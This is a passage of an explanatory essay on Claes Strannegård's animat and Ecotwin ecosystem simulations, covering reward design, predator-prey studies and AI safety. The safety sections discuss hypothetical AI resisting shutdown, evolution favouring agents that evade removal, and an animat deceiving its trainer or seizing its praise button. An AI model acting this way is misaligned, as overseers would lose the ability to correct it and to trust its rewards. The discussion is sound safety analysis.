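(1 − γ)(*H*₁ + γ*H*₂ + γ²*H*₃ + …) − *H*₀

The weights on the future levels add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of future happiness minus present happiness. The animal can't change its present happiness, so it does best by being as happy as possible from now on, with the near future counting most. This is a sensible goal for an animal that goes on living.

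If the animal dies at step *T* and the training episode ends there, the last level, *H*ₜ with *t* = *T*, occurs only once, with weight γ^(*T*−1). This is the same total weight it would have had if the animal had stayed at that level forever. Sudden death at a happiness of 0.8 therefore counts the same as endless life at 0.8. Starvation still counts as bad, because happiness falls before the animal dies. But an animal that is as happy as it can be gains nothing by escaping a predator, and if it expects to get hungry later, it scores slightly higher by being eaten.

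The designers therefore have to discourage sudden death in some other way. Karlsson's study of wolves and deer, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Three-Species Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2021), added a separate penalty of −5 for dying, which is large because the energy part of happiness only ranges from 0 to 1. Karlsson also made the smell of wolves lower a deer's happiness. The 2023 paper, which calls happiness "utility", describes a reward based only on the change in utility, with no penalty for death. That reward still gives a hungry hare in a good meadow a reason to stay alive, but it gives a full hare none.

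### Wolves, copepods and goats

Strannegård and colleagues tested Ecotwin in three studies in 2021. In the first, they simulated grass, deer and wolves to see whether their numbers would rise and fall in cycles. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a classic model from the early twentieth century, predict such cycles. More grass feeds more deer, more deer feed more wolves, the wolves then reduce the deer, and the wolves go hungry. Both runs in the paper showed this pattern, as did the four in Karlsson's thesis.

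Nobody wrote the cycles into the program, but they depended on competent animals. In Karlsson's control, where the animals acted at random, the wolves hardly ever caught a deer and no cycles appeared. But several features of the program helped produce the cycles. The happiness function included the deer's dislike of wolf smell and the wolves' liking for deer smell. Each animal gave birth with a fixed probability per time step, without mating. If a species died out, the program added a new individual, as if one had wandered in from outside, so extinction could not end the cycles.

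The simulated populations also departed from the equations, which assume that the wolves' growth rate increases steadily with the number of deer. In the simulation, the wolves declined at a roughly constant rate when there were fewer than about 20 deer and grew at a roughly constant rate when there were more.

The second study simulated phytoplankton, krill and copepods. Real copepods rise to the surface at night to feed and sink into the dark by day, when predators could see them near the surface. After a million steps of pre-training, the simulated copepods did the same. They also learned to dart away from predators. However, their happiness function depended on light as well as energy, so they didn't have to discover that light is dangerous. They learned to combine feeding with a response to light, which produced the daily migration.

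Kleve and Ferrari, who did the work behind this study, compared two happiness functions of their own with other rewards. Both did better than a simple reward for staying alive, and one did best in all the environments they tested. They also found that earlier rewards based on homeostasis failed in environments where animats eventually die.

In the third study, goats could eat green grass (good), yellow grass (bad but not deadly) and red grass (deadly). Three genes each produced a reflex that blocked eating one colour. A fourth gene, called blue, had no effect and served as a comparison. The gene against red grass came to dominate the population. The gene against yellow grass had no clear advantage over the blue gene, presumably because goats could learn to avoid yellow grass. The gene against green grass kept dying out and reappearing through mutation.

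This is the only one of the three studies in which evolution changed the animals, and it supports the barnacle argument well. A goat can't learn from a meal that kills it, so the reflex has to be inborn. But the researchers had supplied the possible reflexes, and evolution only selected among them. The paper also shows just one run.

### The cost of evolution

A more ambitious simulation would have to evolve the reflexes, the happiness function and perhaps the brain itself. Natural evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to get from simple nervous systems to human intelligence. Repeating even a small part of that search could take more computation than is available, because each candidate has to live in a simulated world before its fitness is known. Twenty genes that are each present or absent allow about a million combinations. The search doesn't have to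 cover them all if each useful gene helps by itself, as the gene against red grass did, but it can take a very long time if several genes are useful only together.

One reply is that a simulation doesn't need to repeat natural history. Engineers can supply working bodies and senses, begin with simple ecosystems and rely largely on learning. Ecotwin's pre-training is one such shortcut, which Karlsson described as a stand-in for the evolution that shapes a species' inborn behaviour. Such shortcuts make the project more feasible but weaken the original argument for it, because they leave less for selection to produce.

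In 2023 Strannegård and colleagues wrote that modelling nervous systems that evolve together with bodies seemed very challenging, conceptually and technically. They set evolution aside and trained their animals with deep reinforcement learning, while acknowledging that real nervous systems did not arise that way.

### From general AI to ecological planning

The purpose also narrowed. The 2021 paper mentioned fishing, forestry and urban development as possible applications, alongside "general AI gyms" in which populations of agents evolve together. The 2023 paper covers only the ecological applications, presenting Ecotwin as a way to test a road or a hunting quota in a model before trying it in nature.

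Its test case was Lilla Amundön, a small island on the Swedish west coast. The team generated the terrain from geographic data, added 1,000 patches of grass and 1,000 dandelions, and trained hares and foxes in a series of increasingly difficult environments. When five hares colonized the island, their numbers grew quickly and then levelled off. With foxes added, both species survived in the first of three runs, only the hares survived in the second, and both died out in the third, where the foxes reproduced slightly faster.

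The team then increased various pressures on the hares step by step, with five runs for each:

- The hares could withstand a road that killed 20% of those crossing it without declining.
- Hunting at 10% had almost no effect, while 40% roughly halved the population.
- A rise in sea level of one to two metres already caused a clear decline, since much of the island is low.

Strannegård and colleagues had not yet compared the model with field data, so these percentages can't justify a hunting quota on the real island. The results of the fox runs also depended heavily on chance and on small changes in the settings. The researchers recommended many runs with many variations before any decision.

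The group's later work modelled ecosystems in the Alps. In *Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they simulated wolves, chamois and vegetation in ten ecosystems and compared the results with empirical data, which they had not done in 2023. They reported realistic population dynamics, life histories and social interactions. In *Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning*, Strannegård, Palka and colleagues (2026) found that their learned model outperformed one with hand-written rules, but they still called such modelling "nascent and experimental".

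In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, a master's thesis that Strannegård supervised, Palak (2026) measured how long simulated populations of sheep and wolves lasted. After long training, the animals that learned did about as well as hand-coded ones. A reward based on energy and water was not significantly better than a reward for survival, but Palak trained only five models with each reward, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Still, together with Kleve and Ferrari's opposite result, this finding suggests that the advantage of need-based rewards depends on the environment.

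In his 2023 interview with the University of Gothenburg, Strannegård described the digital twins of ecosystems as one of four projects. He also named a personal goal of creating an AI program that could match a fruit fly at adapting and surviving in unfamiliar environments. Such a program would have to find food and avoid dangers in places for which nobody had prepared it, so reproducing a fly's body, movements or nerve connections in a simulation would not be enough by itself.

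Palak's thesis contains a small test in this direction. Animals trained on artificial maps did not do significantly worse on maps made from satellite images of Stelvio National Park in the Italian Alps. The terrain was new, but the food, the predators and the rules of the world were the same as in training, whereas all of these may be different for a fly in a strange kitchen.

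## What he has said about safety and the prospects of general AI

An animat that can adapt to unfamiliar environments may also behave in unintended ways. Near the end of their 2018 paper on artificial animals, Strannegård and colleagues briefly discussed alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what people want from it. They called it "intrinsically hard" in the real world. Nobody can foresee every situation that an autonomous agent will meet, and it is difficult to change the agent's goals once it is operating.

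### Training an animat like a dog

They suggested that people could train an animat, first in a simulation and then in a robot body, the way they train dogs. A dog has no interface for reprogramming it, yet people train dogs to guard houses, pull sleds and search for drugs or avalanche victims. The trainer uses rewards that the dog already cares about.

The trainer would need access to the animat's rewards. One option is to raise or lower an existing need, such as energy. Another is to add a need that people control directly, for example through verbal praise and blame. Strannegård and colleagues noted that designers could give this need priority by rescaling the others.

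As an example of such priority, suppose an animat has energy at 0.1 and praise at 0.4. Eating raises energy by 0.1, and obeying a command raises praise by 0.1. The animat picks the action that would leave its lowest need highest, so it eats, because eating would leave that need at 0.2 and obeying would leave it at 0.1. Now suppose the designers rescale energy to the upper half of the range, so that 0 counts as 0.5 and 0.1 counts as 0.55. Eating would then leave the lowest need, praise, at 0.4, while obeying would raise it to 0.5, so the animat obeys even though it is close to starving.

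Praise would also have to wear off, because an animat whose praise is already at 1 gains nothing by obeying. The trainer therefore has to let the level fall from time to time. But a need at 0 is fatal, so harsh blame could kill the animat unless the designers made an exception for praise.

Strannegård and colleagues thought that combining simulation with human reward and punishment might contribute strongly to alignment, but that nobody could guarantee the result, as with dogs. The comparison with dogs is probably too favourable. People have bred dogs to cooperate with them for thousands of years, and a disobedient dog can do only limited damage. An AGI would lack that history and could do far more harm. However, engineers can copy, inspect and reset an animat, which is not possible with a dog.

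### Proof instead of testing

Strannegård and colleagues regarded all autonomous agents as safety-critical, whether they act in software or in a physical body. They argued that testing is not enough, because nobody can test every relevant case. Later experiments by Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, illustrate the problem. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes learning agents that did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. Someone who ran only ten such trials would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

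Ideally, one would prove that an agent always or never does a certain thing in a certain situation. In 2018 there seemed to be no efficient way to do this for neural networks, so Strannegård and colleagues considered neural networks alone unsuitable for controlling autonomous agents. Logic-based systems are easier to verify but do not learn as well. The animat's memory was meant to offer some ability to learn and some verifiability, since it grows through experience but consists of logical nodes with a clear meaning. Designers could require a proof before letting the animat change the structure of its memory.

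This is a sensible idea, but the 2018 paper contains no such proof, and checking structural changes would not be enough. An animat can change its behaviour completely through its local Q-values, without adding a node, so the proof would have to cover those values too. The animat also sometimes tries random actions, and as long as it does, nobody can prove that it will never perform a particular action. A proof can also refer only to what the animat perceives, so a guarantee that it never bites when its "person" sensor is active does not protect a person the sensor misses.

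Ecotwin, the group's later simulator, replaced the readable memory with neural networks, so the 2018 argument does not apply to what its animals learn. However, there is a simple proof that learning cannot make an animal perform an action while a reflex is blocking it, because a blocking reflex always overrides the policy network. This guarantee no longer holds if evolution is free to alter the reflex.

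### Needs that have an upper limit

Many worries about advanced AI concern goals without a limit. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues use the well-known example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such an AI would soon realize it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off. A more general thesis, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces to work by Omohundro and Bostrom, is that capable agents will find certain intermediate aims useful for many different final goals. The usual examples are staying switched on and acquiring resources.

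By contrast, the needs that drive the 2018 animats can't rise above 1, so an animat with full energy gains nothing from more food. Strannegård and colleagues gave a biological reason for this limit, that an animal can only take in so much, and did not present it as a safety measure.

Pihlakas has made the safety argument for AI in general. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Pihlakas argues that an agent with enough of everything can rest instead of looking for further improvements, and so has less reason to do anything extreme. Pihlakas also wants agents to treat excess as harmful, and suggests this reward:

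reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of goal *i*. Because deviations are squared, one large deviation adds a larger penalty than several small ones. If every weight is 1, missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing four targets by 1 each gives a penalty of 4.

A commenter on the essay objected that a moderate agent might build an immoderate one. For example, an AI that wants exactly 100 paper clips in a bin and dislikes effort could easily copy its own program, delete the dislike of effort from the copy, and let the copy work tirelessly to make sure the number is right. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe agent needs. A well-designed agent would also consider the harm its copy might do to its other goals. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the agent has suitable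 other goals and foresees the harm.

Animats would face a similar problem if they became much more capable. There is no limit to what they could do to secure their limited needs. Energy falls at every step, so an animat that can plan has a reason to store food, guard the store and keep rivals away. How far it goes depends partly on the discount rate γ. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value when γ is 0.9, and about 95% when γ is 0.999. An animat with a low γ is therefore less likely to hoard food, but also less likely to survive a winter.

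Whether bounded goals produce moderate behaviour is partly an empirical question, and Pihlakas tested it in a small simulated world of five by five squares. In one task, more food was always better. In others, the agent lost points for having too little or too much. The learning agents included deep Q-networks, which Pihlakas trained from scratch 100 times on each task for about a million steps and then tested on layouts they had not seen. The average scores, in the version of November 2025, were:

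| Task | Random actions | Deep Q-network | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food without an upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Food with an upper limit | −90.75 | −91.56 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, both with upper limits | −181.76 | −184.34 | 16.12 |

The network was almost perfect at collecting food when it could never have too much, but did no better than chance when it had to stop before it had too much. The unfamiliar layouts were not the main reason, since the best deep Q-network scored only −72.91 on the second task even when the layout stayed the same in training and testing. So a goal with an upper limit doesn't make an agent moderate unless the agent also learns to respect the limit. Longer training or another method might work.

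The experiment did not test Strannegård's animats, which consider each need separately and lose nothing by overeating. But his design could represent excess if an engineer made the level of a need fall when the animal has had too much.

Language models had a related difficulty. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep quantities near a target for 100 steps. Both models mostly managed this with one quantity. With two, they sometimes pushed one far too high, often after handling both well for a while. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended with a quantity 10,978 above its target of 100. Near the end, it often added more than 300 units in a step. It gained one point per unit added but lost about 110,000 points per step for the excess, so it was not exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Pihlakas and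 Kuriakose published selected runs without overall failure rates.

### Shutdown and control over rewards

Pihlakas also expects agents with bounded goals to be easier to interrupt, because a simple maximiser treats shutdown as a threat to its one goal. This may be true of an agent whose goals concern paper clips, but an animat's goals concern its own survival. Strannegård and colleagues designed its mechanisms with "long-term vitality as the one and only goal". If an animat understands that a switch can end its life, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if its needs are bounded.

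The 2018 paper does not discuss resistance to shutdown, and its animats are far too simple for the problem to arise. They learn from what happens to them, and an animat learns nothing after it is switched off. To resist shutdown, an animat would have to foresee it, or learn to avoid something unpleasant that regularly comes before it.

Evolution could produce the same behaviour without any understanding. If people regularly remove animats from a breeding population, those that happen to avoid removal will leave more offspring. So the problem is likely to grow as the animats become more intelligent and evolution does more of the design, both of which are aims of the ecosystem path.

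An animat could learn to seize control of its rewards much more easily. It receives a reward whenever its praise level rises, whatever the cause. If it discovers how to deceive its trainer or press the praise button itself, it survives, collects the reward and becomes more likely to do the same again. Because its praise level falls over time, it also has a lasting reason to keep control of the button. The trainer could punish tampering, but only while still in control of the punishment. The 2018 paper does not discuss this risk either, though the risk follows directly from training an animat through a need that people control.

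One possible safety advantage of animal-like AI is that people might understand it better. Simon Laub, who attended the AGI-23 conference, summarized a talk on this subject by Howard Schneider in *Impressions and Links from MlPrague 2023 & AGI 2023* (2023). Schneider warned that an AI whose understanding of the world is alien to ours may fail at human tasks in strange ways. Hunger and fear are at least familiar motives, but an animal whose motives people understand, such as a hungry bear, can still be dangerous.

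### Public statements from 2017 to 2023

Strannegård has said more in public about the limits of existing AI than about its dangers. In 2017 the Swedish foundation Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse (2017) granted 414,000 kronor to a project he led. The project description said that AI programs could drive a car, beat the world champion at Go and summarize medical papers, but that no household robot could help with the dishes, laundry and cleaning. It attributed this to fixed architectures, which developers train once and for all for one task, and proposed to imitate how animals' nervous systems keep changing.

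A year later the foundation gave the project another 256,000 kronor. The example of the household robot appears again in the new description (Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse, 2018), where deep learning is the technology with these limits. According to the description, programmers generally had to tailor a deep learning architecture to each application, and household robots would require a "radical increase" in adaptability. Robot vacuum cleaners had already been on sale for years, so the claim about household robots makes sense only for a robot that can do many different chores.

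Neither text gives a date for AGI. In his 2023 interview with the University of Gothenburg, Strannegård said he sometimes felt uneasy about being seen as an expert who could comment on all sorts of things, such as the future with AI. He was helping to organize AGI-23, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Stockholm in June. He hoped it would give a lot of space to ethical issues and the debate about large language models. It did so at least in part, since Laub describes a workshop there on safety and trust, with a panel that discussed alignment.

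Searches in Swedish that named SVT, Sveriges Radio, *Göteborgs-Posten* and *Ny Teknik* found no prediction from Strannegård of when AGI will arrive and no estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. This doesn't mean he thinks AGI is far away or the risk is small.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who wrote the 2012 paper on transparent neural networks with Strannegård, has been much more outspoken. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He told the university's magazine, GU Journal, in *AI – a threat or reliable!* (2023) that a pause was not enough and that he wanted an international ban on this kind of research. He thought AGI might be 20 to 30 years away but would most likely arrive within a decade, or even the next year. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he described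 AI as the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s. Their joint work is no reason to attribute these views to Strannegård.

### The claims compared with AI in late 2026

In 2018, Strannegård and colleagues contrasted the animat path with problem domains that included IQ tests, language comprehension, theorem proving and board games. General-purpose AI has since advanced most through language and mathematics, and simulated animals have produced nothing comparable. The leading models of late 2026 grew out of programs that learned to predict text, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

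Language models count against the diagnosis in the grant descriptions. A typical language model has a fixed architecture, and a single model can write a program, translate a letter and solve an equation. It can often take on a new task from a written instruction, with no change to the network. Programmers don't have to tailor the architecture to each application, as the 2018 description suggested they would. This doesn't refute a forecast, because Strannegård and colleagues called their own path "very promising" without predicting that the others would fail.

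The paper's proposal to train animats with praise and blame has done better, since ChatGPT was trained in a similar way. Moa Johansson, an AI researcher in Gothenburg, explained in the GU Journal that people had rated ChatGPT's answers as good or less good, and that its developers had used these ratings to train it. ChatGPT, however, has no bodily needs that compete with the praise.

Strannegård's approach also addresses how general intelligence could arise in a creature that has only its senses, its needs and its surroundings. Language models leave this question open because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is already a product of human intelligence. The question is worth studying even if the answer turns out not to be the quickest way to build an AGI.

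Household robots need a separate assessment, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and still be unable to control a hand picking up a wet glass. A fair test would be whether one robot can do the dishes, laundry and cleaning in a home it has never seen, without a person controlling it remotely. If robots still fail this test, that supports Strannegård's view that adaptability is a central difficulty, but it would not show that memories that grow or bodily needs are the solution, since no animat has done housework.
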